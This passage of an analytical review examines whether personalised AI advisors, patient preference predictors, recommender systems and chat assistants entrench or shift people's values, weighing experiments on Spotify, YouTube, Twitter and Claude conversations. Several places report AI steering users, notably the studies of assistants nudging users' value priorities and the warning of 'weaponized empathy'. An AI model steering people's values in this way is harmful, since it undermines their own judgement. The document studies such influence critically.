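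In the second part of the study, which concerned influence, the researchers paired participants and selected dilemmas on which the two participants' individual models predicted opposite answers. The participants disagreed on 43% of these dilemmas, compared with 37% of dilemmas selected by a model without this training. When they disagreed, each person took the predicted side 77% of the time, compared with 48% for the model without this training. Deng and colleagues conclude that AI systems can manipulate people's moral choices by selecting the information they see.

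The results don't support such a strong conclusion, because they could have occurred without anyone changing their mind. If two participants' models predict opposite answers, and each participant independently gives the predicted answer 63.4% of the time, both predictions will be right in 40% of cases and both wrong in 13%. The participants will disagree only in these cases, so about 75% of their disagreements will go in the predicted direction. This is close to the 77% observed, even if the selection influences nobody's judgement. Showing influence would have required giving similar people the same dilemma after different selections of earlier material and finding that their answers differed.

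An advisor's choice of questions could still distort its evidence. Suppose it asks the accountant mainly about dilemmas in which it predicts she will put her career first, and she answers honestly. Her record will then contain many answers in favour of her career, even though her values haven't changed and she might have put her children first in the dilemmas the advisor left out.

### Patients who can no longer decide

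A person who is unconscious or has severe dementia may need a treatment decision that they cannot make. Often no option is clearly best medically, because one may offer a longer life and another a more comfortable one. Doctors then frequently turn to a surrogate, such as a relative, who should try to decide as the patient would have. Surrogates often predict the patient's choice wrongly, and many find the responsibility very stressful.

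Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor that would survey the public about hypothetical treatments and use a patient's demographics to estimate what the patient would have chosen. Critics objected that even an accurate estimate would ignore the patient's own values and reasons. A group of ethicists, including Savulescu, Rid and Wendler, responded with a personalised version, the P4, which would be a language model fine-tuned on data such as the patient's writing, health records, questionnaire answers and interviews. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues reply to all the published criticisms they know of, including fifteen commentaries in one journal, in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). They intend the P4 to inform surrogates and doctors, who would remain responsible for the decision.

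Earp and colleagues have not yet completed and formally tested a P4. They cite a prototype that uses somewhat different methods and reached a mean accuracy of up to 70.6%. Its developers say it matched or exceeded typical estimates for human surrogates, which suggests that those estimates are about 70% or lower. A close relative's accuracy may therefore be fairly easy to beat. Earp and colleagues also mention evidence that a predictor with only basic demographic data could match surrogates. Judging the 70.6% would require knowing how often a predictor that always chose the most common answer would have been right.

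Earp and colleagues are more optimistic about interviews. They say that "something like 85% accuracy", a figure from Park and colleagues' original results, would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But that figure is adjusted for how consistently participants repeated their own answers. If they repeated about 80% of them, it corresponds to about 68% of answers matching, which is no better than the prototype. The surrogate estimates would need the same adjustment to be comparable with the 85% figure. Opinions on social questions may also be easier or harder to predict than decisions about life support.

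Several critics doubt that the P4's answer would really be the patient's. Sharadin objects that irrelevant details of a prompt, such as its politeness or wording, can change a language model's answer, so it is hard to say which answer is the model's prediction about the patient. Earp and colleagues reply that developers can test different prompts and combine the results, and that the framing of a question affects people too. This reply seems reasonable if the answers mostly agree, but if a polite question produces "continue treatment" and a blunt one produces "stop", combining them would hide how unreliable the prediction was.

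Starke and Jox, who later helped develop the prototype, worry that a fine-tuned model could fall back on the views most common in its original training data. Earp and colleagues call this a technical problem and say that we can only speculate about its extent until someone tests a P4. The digital twins that accepted the dangerous vaccine suggest that the problem occurs with at least some models and questions. Park and colleagues' later simulations suggest that better personal data and newer models can reduce it.

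Testing a predictor on the patients who need it is very difficult, because they can't say whether it is right, and those who recover may have been changed by their illness. Researchers therefore present hypothetical situations to people who can still make decisions, ask what they would want, and compare their answers with the predictions. Earp and colleagues also suggest studying people shortly before they lose the ability to decide. They describe no trial in which a predictor was used to guide patients' care.

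Other critics worry that relatives who disagree with the P4 might feel obliged to prove it wrong. The user of Lang's advisor has a similar burden, because she has to show that her values have changed. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives already have to give reasons when they disagree with doctors, and that families could choose not to use the P4. One of their anonymous reviewers doubted that it would remain optional in practice, because relatives might feel they had to use it once hospitals offered it.

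### Fidelity when the person cannot revise

An advisor that preserves the accountant's old values may hold her back. But a patient who has permanently lost the ability to reflect on her values has no new considered view for the P4 to suppress. Following the values she last held is a way of respecting her, so a conservative predictor is appropriate in this setting.

The same inability makes mistakes more serious. The accountant can correct or ignore an advisor that wrongly tells her she puts pay first, but an unconscious patient cannot, and a wrong decision about life support may be irreversible. The P4 would therefore need to reflect its user's values more accurately than an ordinary advisor does, especially her most recent ones. For example, a man might write for twenty years that he would want every possible treatment, then watch his father die on a ventilator and tell his sister that he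 would refuse one. If he had a stroke six months later, a model that weighted all his statements equally would probably get his wishes wrong, while his sister might get them right.

Bishop, another critic, argues that such predictors can't account for the insights and experiences that transform people. Earp and colleagues answer that relatives also rely on memories of the patient, and that the P4 could include data from the patient's last few weeks, whereas a written statement of wishes may be many years old. Recent data would help the man on the ventilator only if they included some record of his change of mind, such as something he wrote.

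Ballantyne and Style make a more helpful suggestion, which is to use the P4 to draft a statement of wishes while the patient can still read and correct it. The man could then have struck out the prediction about ventilators, if he had reviewed the draft after his father's death. His corrections would also have shown the developers where the model was wrong, which they could not learn from him after his stroke.

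Some patients who can no longer make medical decisions can still express wishes. A woman might once have said she would refuse antibiotics if she developed dementia, yet now have dementia and seem to enjoy her days. Earp and colleagues think such present attitudes may deserve consideration in their own right, as well as being clues to earlier values. Co-reasoning can't resolve the Anchoring Problem in such a case, since she may be unable to explain whether or why her values have changed.

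### Predicting a choice the person rejects

Earp and colleagues agree with Schwan, one of their critics, that the P4 should not aim to predict whatever the patient would actually have chosen. It should recommend the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values. For example, someone with a severe fear of needles might have refused an injection that she needed and, apart from the fear, wanted. But tests of predictors compare their output with what people say they would choose. If she said she would refuse the injection, the test would count a P4's correct recommendation of it as an error.

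The scores for digital twins have the same limitation. Suppose the accountant has resolved to stop working late, but still says yes nine times out of ten when her manager asks. A model that always predicts "yes" will be 90% accurate, while one that predicts what she thinks she should do will be 10% accurate. Adjusting for how consistent her choices are doesn't help, because she lapses so regularly. If the advisor simply recommended the option it predicted, the more accurate model would keep telling her to work late.

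An accurate forecast could still be useful to an advisor that had separate information about her values. If the forecast showed that she usually gives in when her manager asks in person, the advisor could suggest that she always promise an answer by email the next morning.

Developers could instead train a model to predict which choices a person will regret. They would have to record what people chose and ask them about it weeks or months later. This might work well for overtime, where the accountant's regret would be good evidence that she had acted against her values. It would work less well for a decision such as whether to have a child, because she might be glad whichever choice she made. Even where the forecast was right, she would still have to decide what to do, as Queloz argues.

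## Evidence from recommender systems

The prediction experiments tested models on answers the models had not influenced. But once people use an advisor, its advice affects the choices it later learns from. Recommender systems have worked this way since the 1990s and are the longest-running large-scale example of software that infers what people want from what they do. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates from 2008 that recommendations drove 35% of product choices on Amazon and 60% of viewing choices on Netflix.

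### The feedback loop

A music service predicts which songs a listener will play, puts them at the top of her screen, and adds whatever she plays to the data for its next prediction. She can't play a song she never comes across, so the data don't show whether she would have liked it. She also plays some songs partly because they were at the top. The new data therefore reflect both her taste and the service's earlier predictions.

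Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this loop with communities of 100 users. At each step, ten new items appeared and every user picked one. Each user's choice depended on how much an item appealed to her and on its place in her list. Under their formula, an item in tenth place had to appeal to her about six times as much as the item in first place before she would pick it. Some recommenders learned from users' choices only once, while others retrained at every step on all earlier choices, including those they had prompted.

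Chaney and colleagues measured how alike users' choices became by pairing each user with the most similar other user and dividing the number of items both had picked by the number that either had picked. If two users picked 50 items each and had 20 in common, the overlap would be 20/80, or 25%. They compared this overlap with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes. With a single round of training, users became slightly more alike than in that ideal case, then drifted back. With constant retraining, the excess overlap kept growing, and users gained no extra enjoyment from it. The users who benefited least from the recommendations were generally those whose choices had moved closest to those of the user they were paired with.

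Chaney and colleagues assumed in their simulation that users' preferences never change, so the convergence they found was only in behaviour. An analyst who inferred users' tastes from the records would have wrongly concluded that people were becoming more alike. The simulation therefore supports the part of Leuenberger's self-fulfilling prophecy in which the record comes to match the system's guess, but it can't show whether the person ever does.

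The simulated users also knew, on average, 98% of each item's value to them before choosing it. Real listeners know much less about an unfamiliar song, so a real recommender can help them more. Overlap between users differs from conservatism, since a person could become more like other users by changing a great deal.

In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting choices differently to correct for the recommender's influence could both reduce the excess overlap and increase enjoyment. They say services should at least record what they recommended alongside what people did. A personalised advisor could easily do this. If it recorded which overtime decisions the accountant had made on its advice, it could leave them out when estimating how much she values pay. It could also occasionally withhold advice to see what she chose on her own.

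### Whether recommendations narrow what people consume

Spotify ran a large randomised test of this question in the spring of 2019. For two weeks, 852,937 paying subscribers in seventeen countries who had never played a podcast on the service saw a row of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of their home screen. For about half of them, a model picked the podcasts based on their music listening and demographic details. The others saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of their age group, gender and country.

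People with the personalised row played 29% more podcasts. Holtz and colleagues measured the variety of each person's listening with Shannon entropy:

H = –Σ s_c ln(s_c)

Here s_c is the share of a person's listening that falls in category c, such as comedy or true crime, and the sum runs over Spotify's thirteen categories. Someone who listens to only one category scores 0, and someone who divides her time equally between two scores 0.69. Among people who played at least one podcast, the average score was 11.5% lower in the personalised group. The other group averaged about 0.62, the score of a person who spends 69% of her listening on one category and 31% on another. A score 11.5% lower corresponds to a split of about 76% and 24%.

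Holtz and colleagues point out a weakness in this comparison. The personalised row increased the number of people who tried a podcast by 36%, and these extra listeners may have been the kind who try one show and stop. Holtz and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect on people who would have listened under either condition. Their entropy fell too, by 0.07, though the estimate assumes that age, gender and length of membership capture the relevant differences between them and the extra listeners. However, if people who played nothing count as having an entropy of 0, the personalised row increased average entropy by 21%, because more people tried podcasts.

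It also made listeners less similar to one another, by 6% on the measure Holtz and colleagues used, even as each person listened to a narrower range. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, users became more alike.

Some of the narrowing spread to podcasts that people found for themselves. In the parts of the app that the experiment didn't change, entropy was 3% lower in the personalised group, compared with 18% lower on the home screen. This may be an early sign of changing taste, but the differences shrank quickly in the weeks after the experiment, and some vanished. Spotify gave everyone the personalised row in late May, which would itself have removed part of the difference.

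The experiment tested personalisation without the feedback loop. Spotify fixed each person's ten recommendations beforehand and hid the row as soon as the person played a podcast, so people's choices during the experiment did not affect which podcasts the row recommended.

Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, studied recommenders that keep learning. They took a month of listening by over 100 million people, about 70 billion plays, and mapped the songs so that those that often share a playlist lay close together. They measured how tightly each person's songs clustered on this map. For the vast majority of people, songs chosen by an algorithm or a playlist editor clustered more tightly than songs they had looked up or saved themselves. Over a year, listeners whose taste broadened also shifted from songs chosen for them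 towards their own collections.

These are correlations. Anderson and colleagues suggest that people may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same, and search on their own when they want to explore. If so, the algorithm would be satisfying a preference for sameness that it did not create.

Companies may also have a commercial reason to avoid narrowing their users' taste. In their data, among people who listened equally often, those with broad taste were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave Spotify within a year, and users of the free version with broad taste were up to 35 points more likely to start paying. This may be because people who love music listen more broadly. But if broad listening itself keeps people subscribed, a company that looked a year ahead would have less reason to narrow its users' taste than Leuenberger supposes.

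The older evidence points the other way. In *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014), Nguyen, Hui and colleagues followed users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota, through their rating histories. They measured the variety of films by the tags users gave them. The films the site recommended became slightly more alike over time. But people who watched the recommended films narrowed their viewing less than others did, and rated their films higher. GroupLens, the research group, calls this "a surprise result" in its account of the study, *Taking Recommendations Improves Consumption Diversity*.

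| Study | Comparison | Result for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Holtz and colleagues | Podcasts matched to the person, against podcasts popular with similar people | Less variety among those who listened |
| Anderson and colleagues | Programmed listening, against the same person's own choices | Less variety for the vast majority |
| Nguyen and colleagues | People who followed recommendations, against people who didn't | Less narrowing among followers |

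The results conflict less than they seem to, because each study compares recommendations with a different baseline. A personalised list can be narrower than a list of hits or what a keen listener finds on her own, yet broader than the viewing of someone who ignores recommendations and watches one thriller after another. Users in the MovieLens study also chose for themselves whether to follow the site's suggestions, and those who did may have been more curious to begin with. Only the podcast experiment rules out that explanation, but it lasted two weeks.

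The effect on variety also depends on the kind of user. *Follow the guides* (2021), a study of music streaming, sorted listeners into four types and found that recommendations by algorithms and by editors could push variety in opposite directions, depending strongly on the type. Results also depend on whether variety is measured for each person or across the whole group. Holtz and colleagues discuss an earlier field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, in which recommendations left individual variety unchanged or slightly higher but reduced variety across the group. They give the example of four people who each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. If a recommender gets all four to consume A and B, each person consumes two items instead of one, but the group as a whole consumes only two different items instead of four.

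None of these measures would detect conservatism reliably. The accountant's twelve decisions favoured pay eight times and time four times, which gives an entropy of 0.64. If her next twelve favoured time eight times and pay four times, the entropy would still be 0.64, although her priorities had reversed. If she then always chose time, her entropy would fall to 0, and a researcher would record extreme narrowing even though she had gone from mostly choosing pay to never choosing it. Variety is still worth measuring, because people who never meet anything unfamiliar have fewer chances to develop new tastes. But a test of conservatism would have to track which things people choose, and whether they move away from their old favourites more slowly than they otherwise would.

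Hosseinmardi and colleagues built automated YouTube accounts that copied the viewing histories of people who watched extreme political content, then switched the accounts to moderate videos. According to The Brighter Side of News' *YouTube’s algorithm isn’t radicalizing people, study finds*, the recommendations beside each video became moderate after about 30 videos, while those on the homepage changed more slowly. The effect of earlier viewing was therefore fairly short-lived, at least on the recommendations beside each video. The accounts also watched less partisan content on average than the people they copied, which suggests that those people were seeking it out.

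### Whether recommendations change opinions

All the results so far concern what people watch or listen to, which a recommender could change without affecting what they believe or care about. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, measured both viewing and attitudes. They built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 Americans, one on gun control and three on the minimum wage.

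In the first three experiments, participants answered questions about the issue and came back a week later to watch videos. After each video they chose the next from four suggestions, watching up to five videos in total. For some participants, two suggestions agreed with the video they had just seen and two disagreed, while others got a slanted set in which three agreed and one disagreed. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and afterwards participants answered the questions again.

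The slanted suggestions changed what people watched. Averaged over the three experiments, they raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points, compared with balanced suggestions. Opinions hardly changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the first three experiments could reliably detect effects of between 0.02 and 0.04, and they found few. The exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted suggestions made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who began with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative.

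However, the slant was a weak treatment. Each person made at most four choices, so a difference of 6 to 12 points is only a quarter to a half of one video, and it would be surprising if that changed many minds about gun control. The first video, which participants did not choose, had a clearer effect. Moderates who started with a liberal video ended up with different opinions from those who started with a conservative one, and the estimated differences were two or three times the smallest effect of slant the experiments could reliably detect. Short videos can therefore shift opinions a little, at least in people without firm ones. Liu and colleagues used a stronger treatment in their fourth experiment, which assigned people to sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. Across all four experiments, they report no substantial effect on political attitudes.

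They say they can't rule out effects of watching for months or years, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. They would not have detected a shift of 0.01 per session, and if such shifts added up, they would reach 0.1 after ten sessions. The shifts might equally fade between sessions, as the podcast effects did.

Liu and colleagues looked for people becoming more extreme, whereas critics of AI advisors fear that people will stay the same. The experiments have some bearing on that fear. If slanted suggestions kept people's views from changing, people who received balanced suggestions should have moved further from their original views than those who received slanted ones, and for the most part they didn't. But few people would have reconsidered the minimum wage that week anyway. A recommender can slow a change only in someone who has started to change, so a better test would recruit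 such people, for example after a move or the birth of a child.

Liu and colleagues describe a longer study by Haroon and colleagues, in which nudges led more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research is mixed. Some experiments found that slanted content polarised people, while others suggested that hiding opposing views could reduce polarisation, because those views provoke a backlash.

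Opinions on a policy are also easier to change than values. A woman might change her mind about the minimum wage because a video persuaded her that it puts people out of work, while still caring just as much about the low-paid. These experiments would detect a change in how much she cares only if it also affected her view of the policy.

### Engagement and considered preferences

A recommender can also mislead by treating a click as a considered choice. Kleinberg and colleagues showed theoretically how this could happen on a platform that measured only what people watched. Milli, Carroll and colleagues looked for the problem on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). At the time of the study, Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of response, such as replying, reposting or lingering on a post for two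 minutes.

In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that the algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten latest posts from accounts the person followed. The second set was a baseline that reflected only the person's own decisions about whom to follow. Participants then reviewed both sets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

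For political posts, engagement was not a good guide to what people wanted. Participants did not prefer the posts picked by Twitter's algorithm to a simple list of the latest ones. The algorithm's selection contained more anger and more hostility towards the other political side, and left readers feeling worse about that side. Yet earlier randomised experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. A system that used time spent to infer their values would have inferred that they wanted more of the same posts.

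Readers also felt stronger emotions of every kind that Milli and colleagues measured, including happiness, so some may have enjoyed posts they said they didn't want. Survey answers can also mislead, since people may give the answer that sounds better. A man who tells researchers he wants fewer angry posts about politics may be reporting a considered view, or may be embarrassed by how much he likes them. The study found that survey answers and engagement differ, but which is closer to a person's values depends on the sort of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

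To see what would happen if Twitter ranked posts by people's answers, Milli and colleagues also built each person a feed of the collected posts that person had said they valued most. These feeds contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than those chosen by Twitter's algorithm, but they may also have contained more posts that agreed with what the person already thought.

That last result matters for personalised advisors because, when behaviour is a misleading guide to what people value, the usual remedy is to ask them what they want. Asking may correct for impulse but also make the system more conservative. If the accountant told her advisor which kinds of job she wanted to hear about, she would probably leave out the kinds she had never considered. The result is tentative, though. This part of Milli and colleagues' analysis was exploratory, and nobody used the new feeds for even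 a day, so the study could not show whether people's opinions would harden.

Platforms already use some stated preferences. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop of 18 experts on seven major platforms, who agreed that many companies train models to predict how users would answer questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" The experts also agreed that ranking by these predictions can make users more likely to stay. But people answer such questions far less often than they click, so rankings still depend mostly on engagement. An advisor that talks with its user could ask more easily, and would have far fewer clicks to outweigh the answers.

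### Recommenders designed for self-development

Some researchers have proposed recommenders that would help people change. In *Behaviorism Is Not Enough* (2016), Michael Ekstrand and Martijn Willemsen argued that designers should listen to what users say about their goals as well as watch what they do. Someone who wants to eat better or learn about unfamiliar music needs suggestions that take her a small step towards that goal, which can't be inferred from a record of her current choices. Their proposal resembles Lang's advisor, which has a separate model of the aspirational self, but it applies to films and recipes.

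In *Recommender Systems for Self-Actualization* (2016), Bart Knijnenburg and colleagues aimed to help people discover and understand their own tastes, whether or not they had a goal in mind. Besides the usual list of best matches, their system would offer lists of things it predicts the user will hate, things it can't make predictions about, things few people have tried yet, and things that divide opinion. A user who watched a film from the predicted-hate list and did hate it would know something more definite about her taste. If she loved it, she would have exposed a mistake that ordinary recommendations might never have revealed, since they would have left the film out.

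Such lists would therefore also weaken the feedback loop. Applied to careers, they might have led the accountant to training junior staff, which, going by Leuenberger's argument, a good advisor would steer her away from. They wouldn't help her much with overtime, because she already knows what she thinks about it and needs help acting on it. Ekstrand and Willemsen's approach is the better model for that.

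Both papers set out ideas without testing them on users, but narrower studies suggest where the difficulties lie. In *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders*, Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023) write that users find a recommender useless if its suggestions are too narrow, but impersonal if it suggests too many things they don't like.

Anderson and colleagues ran a week-long randomised test with 540,000 users of Spotify's free version, ordering the songs in some popular playlists either by similarity to the user's taste or by general popularity. Ordering by similarity increased listening by 26% among people with narrow taste and by 10% among people with broad taste. Switching from similarity to popularity would therefore reduce listening by about 20% in the first group and 9% in the second. These results indicate that the people with the most room to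 broaden their taste would respond worst to a system that stopped catering to it. A company that judged the change by a week's listening would probably drop it.

The YouTube nudges that Haroon and colleagues tested led people to watch more balanced news, so a recommender can broaden what people see. Self-development would also require people to come to care about something new and, some time later, to be glad that they had. To test for this, researchers would have to ask users at the start what they hoped to become, then follow up months later, when some might have changed their minds about the goal.

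### From songs and posts to careers and moral questions

The feedback loop probably matters more for a personalised advisor than for a music service, which receives new evidence every few minutes. YouTube's sidebar took about 30 videos to adjust to a change in viewing. A keen viewer could watch that many in a few evenings, but few people make 30 career decisions in a lifetime. If an advisor started with the wrong idea of the accountant's values, it could take years to gather enough evidence to correct it, and by then it would have advised her on most of the decisions in her record.

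People also think more carefully about accepting a transfer to another city than about letting the next song play, so the accountant may follow her advisor less often than she follows a playlist. But her mistakes would be more serious, because a firm that she turns down will hire someone else, while she can still play a skipped song the next day.

Of the findings on recommender systems, the small effects on opinion apply least well to advisors. A recommender ranks items and leaves people to judge them for themselves, whereas an advisor tells its user what she should do and gives reasons, often based on a description of her. In the 2023 experiment with ChatGPT, advice on a moral dilemma influenced people's judgements even though the advice was inconsistent, while in Liu and colleagues' experiments a slanted list of videos had little effect on people's opinions. A null result for recommended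 lists is therefore weak evidence that advice would be harmless.

The gap between engagement and considered preference probably exists for careers too. The accountant's late nights at work may be no better a guide to what she wants than the minutes that Twitter's users spent on angry posts. Moral advice also lacks the quick feedback that a music service gets when a listener skips a song within seconds. If the accountant follows bad advice about whether to report a colleague, she may not realise for years that it was bad, or may never realise it if she has adopted the advisor's view.

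## Evidence from AI assistants

General-purpose AI assistants are the closest thing to a personalised advisor that is widely used. Several store information about their users, and people ask them whether to change jobs or leave a partner.

An assistant with a memory is a personalised advisor only if it also infers the user's values. If the accountant mentions that she has two children and works long hours, an assistant can store both facts and use them to make its answers more relevant without judging which matters more to her. It starts to advise by her values once it concludes that she puts her family before her career, or the reverse. She can easily check a stored fact, but to dispute a conclusion she needs to know what it is based on. A language model can also infer her priorities again from old conversations each time she asks for advice, leaving no stored conclusion for her to correct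 or delete.

### Values inferred from casual conversation

*AI and My Values* tested how well a language model infers people's values. Twenty people, mostly in their early twenties and recruited through personal and professional networks, spent several weeks texting a chatbot called Day, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Its instructions were to chat like a good friend and didn't mention values. Participants sent it an average of 159 messages each. They also completed Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, which divides his ten values into 19 narrower ones, and rated how much each item sounded like them on a scale from 1 to 6.

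A model then read each person's chats and filled in the questionnaire on that person's behalf. It gave the same rating as the participant 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Ratings picked at random would match 17% of the time and come within one point at most half the time.

Closeness alone doesn't show that the model learned something personal, so the researchers also calculated weighted kappa. This measure gives partial credit for near misses but subtracts the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

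| Value | Model within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 59% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 79% | 0.41 |
| Care for people close to oneself | 76% | 0.33 |
| Tradition | 54% | 0.15 |
| Wealth | 49% | 0.11 |
| Freedom to develop one's own ideas | 75% | 0.01 |

The model was usually close in estimating how much participants valued the freedom to develop their own ideas, but its ratings barely distinguished one participant from another, probably because almost everyone in this young group cared about that freedom. Across the whole questionnaire, the model tended to overestimate how much participants valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. Digital twins likewise reflect the leanings of their language model.

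The model also treated a participant's failure to mention a subject as evidence. One man rated his country's security at 5, but the model gave it 2 because he had never mentioned it. Another told Day about the cheap kebab he ate for lunch, and the model cited it as a sign that he didn't care about being wealthy. A third participant said that if she kept talking about her job, Day's impression of her would come only from her job. If the accountant used an assistant mostly for work, its record would make her look more devoted to her career than she is.

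Participants still thought the results were fairly good. When they compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 preferred the one based on their own questionnaire answers and 5 preferred the model's. They also chose questions, such as what love means to them, for a model to answer in their name, and rated how much the answers sounded like them. Answers based on their chats scored 4.8 out of 6, and answers based only on their 19 questionnaire scores got 4.6. Even answers based on random values got 3.7, partly because they were pleasant and general.

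An average of more than three hours of conversation therefore gave the model little advantage over a questionnaire that takes about twenty minutes. The ratings reflect both the content and the style of an answer, so part of that small advantage may come from imitating how the participant talks. A developer who wants to know someone's broad values can ask them directly, which is quick and works about as well.

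### Whether a profile informs or defines a person

After comparing the charts, participants could read the model's reasons for each rating. This part of the study comes closest to testing whether a profile gives people information about themselves or changes who they think they are. Some participants revised their view of themselves after reading the reasons, though *AI and My Values* doesn't give a number. By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values, but that figure doesn't show how many had changed their view of themselves.

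Some of the revisions look like gains in self-knowledge. One woman had given caring for nature a 5, and the model gave it a 2. On reflection she thought the difference was fair, because she cared about nature but did little for it. Other participants realised from the model's reasons that they had misread a question. Participants could also disagree with the model. When it described one man as wanting power over people, he answered that he asked probing questions out of curiosity.

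The man who had never mentioned national security is harder to classify. When he read the model's reason for its low rating, he agreed and said that he just didn't think about the subject. The researchers regard this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, because the model's only evidence was that he had never mentioned the subject. But he may instead have given the questionnaire a respectable answer and then noticed that he didn't mean it, and the interview provided no way to tell which explanation was right.

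A follow-up could do better by showing some people their own profile and others a profile with a few ratings deliberately changed, then asking everyone to fill in the questionnaire again a month later. The profile would be informing people if they accepted only the true ratings, but defining them if they moved towards the false ones just as readily. Giubilini and colleagues count a user's rejection of iSAGE's description as useful reflection, but that benefit depends on users being able to tell a wrong description from a right one.

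The researchers also worry that a stored profile could record a passing state as a lasting trait. One participant chatted with Day during exam stress, and another while socially anxious. People's values are also still changing in their early twenties, so a profile from one month may soon be out of date.

Participants worried more about who would hold such profiles than about the analysis itself. Fourteen said they did not feel uneasy about seeing their conversations analysed, but 17 were concerned about companies building profiles of people's values. The researchers warn of "weaponized empathy", in which an assistant uses its understanding of a person to steer them while sounding caring. They also say that chats reveal the values of people who never agreed to take part. When the accountant complains about her manager or her mother, the assistant receives information about them too.

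As a remedy, they suggest adding friction. An assistant could give reasons against its own reading, show the messages it relied on, or ask the user what she thinks before giving its conclusion. Asking first also records her view before the assistant can influence it.

### Assistants that shift values without a profile

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, found that a short conversation with an assistant that knew nothing about its user shifted people's priorities, and in much the same direction for three different products. An assistant that doesn't know a user's values can't be holding them in place, so this suggests that assistants can also affect values in other ways.

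In each of three rounds, the study's 200 American participants read a real dilemma that someone had posted online, wrote advice to that person, and rated 19 items from Schwartz's questionnaire. In one dilemma, a person had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner was happy. Only the second round involved AI. In that round, the researchers randomly assigned 150 people to discuss the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the other 50 to read a fixed AI-written text that set out the considerations already in the dilemma. The assistants had instructions to help people reason and never to recommend anything or argue for a value.

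The main measure was how much weight people gave to personal values over social ones:

personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement)/7 – (conservation + self-transcendence)/2

Openness covers self-direction, stimulation and hedonism; self-enhancement covers achievement and power; and self-transcendence covers concern for other people and for nature. Each term is the person's average rating for the items in that group, minus her average rating for all 19 items. The multipliers 4 and 3 are the numbers of items in the openness and self-enhancement groups.

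All four groups started on the social side, with average scores between –0.29 and –0.47. Compared with people who only read a text, those who talked with ChatGPT moved 0.43 points towards personal values, those who talked with Claude 0.38, and those who talked with Gemini 0.31. These shifts equal 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations and came mainly from higher ratings for self-enhancement. Ratings for concern for others changed little, though they fell relative to those for other values.

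The shift was brief. By the end of the third round, which took about six minutes, the differences from the reading group were between –0.06 and 0.08 and no longer statistically significant. A new difference appeared in that round. People who had talked with an assistant varied less than the reading group in how sharply they ranked some values above others, although they did not converge on the same ranking.

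These results count against the idea that assistants only preserve values. The assistants shifted their users' values without having any record of those users. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the direction of the shift reflects the models' own leanings, since earlier studies found that commercial models favour the values of Western, educated and rich populations. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation. It had no group that discussed the dilemma with another person, so any conversation might have had the same effect. People in the assistant groups also spent a few minutes longer on the second round, and may have thought about the dilemma more.

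The experiment also doesn't show that assistants change people's values, meaning here the reasons they would stand by on reflection. A shift that fades in minutes is closer to a change in what someone is thinking about. Participants also considered strangers' dilemmas, not their own. The effect could be weaker when people decide about their own lives and know what they want, or stronger if they talk to the assistant for longer and disclose more.

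Even a brief shift may matter if it comes while someone is deciding. Suppose the accountant would choose pay over time in half of her decisions if left alone, and that talking to an assistant adds 0.4 to her log-odds of choosing pay for the next 15 minutes. If she decides within those 15 minutes, she will choose pay about 60% of the time. After twelve such decisions, she will have chosen pay about seven times instead of six, although her values between conversations never changed. An advisor that learned from these choices would attribute the difference to her values rather than to the assistant.

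The same problem affects an advisor that asks its user about her values. If it asks at the end of a conversation about a job offer, her answer may partly reflect the conversation. Rahman and colleagues recommend asking beforehand, or again after a delay.

Users would probably find such a shift hard to notice. How much participants liked or trusted their assistant didn't predict how far they moved. Their advice also didn't become more alike. It contained words and ideas from each person's own conversation, so it looked individual even though the groups had moved the same way. A personalised advisor's profile could pull the user towards her old values while the underlying model pushes all users in one direction.

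### Real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude of their own accord during one week of December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, a language model classified the conversations and summarised common patterns.

To separate harmful influence from ordinary changes of mind, the researchers define a value judgement as distorted if it is inauthentic, meaning that it doesn't reflect the person's own values. Changing one's behaviour, losing a skill or deferring to an adviser doesn't count as distortion in itself. In their example, someone who believes that a forest matters is deciding whether to support a project that would clear it. During a conversation with an assistant, she is unconsciously pressured into the view that economic needs should come first. If she had instead thought about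 her unemployed neighbours and concluded that jobs mattered more, that would count as a development of her values.

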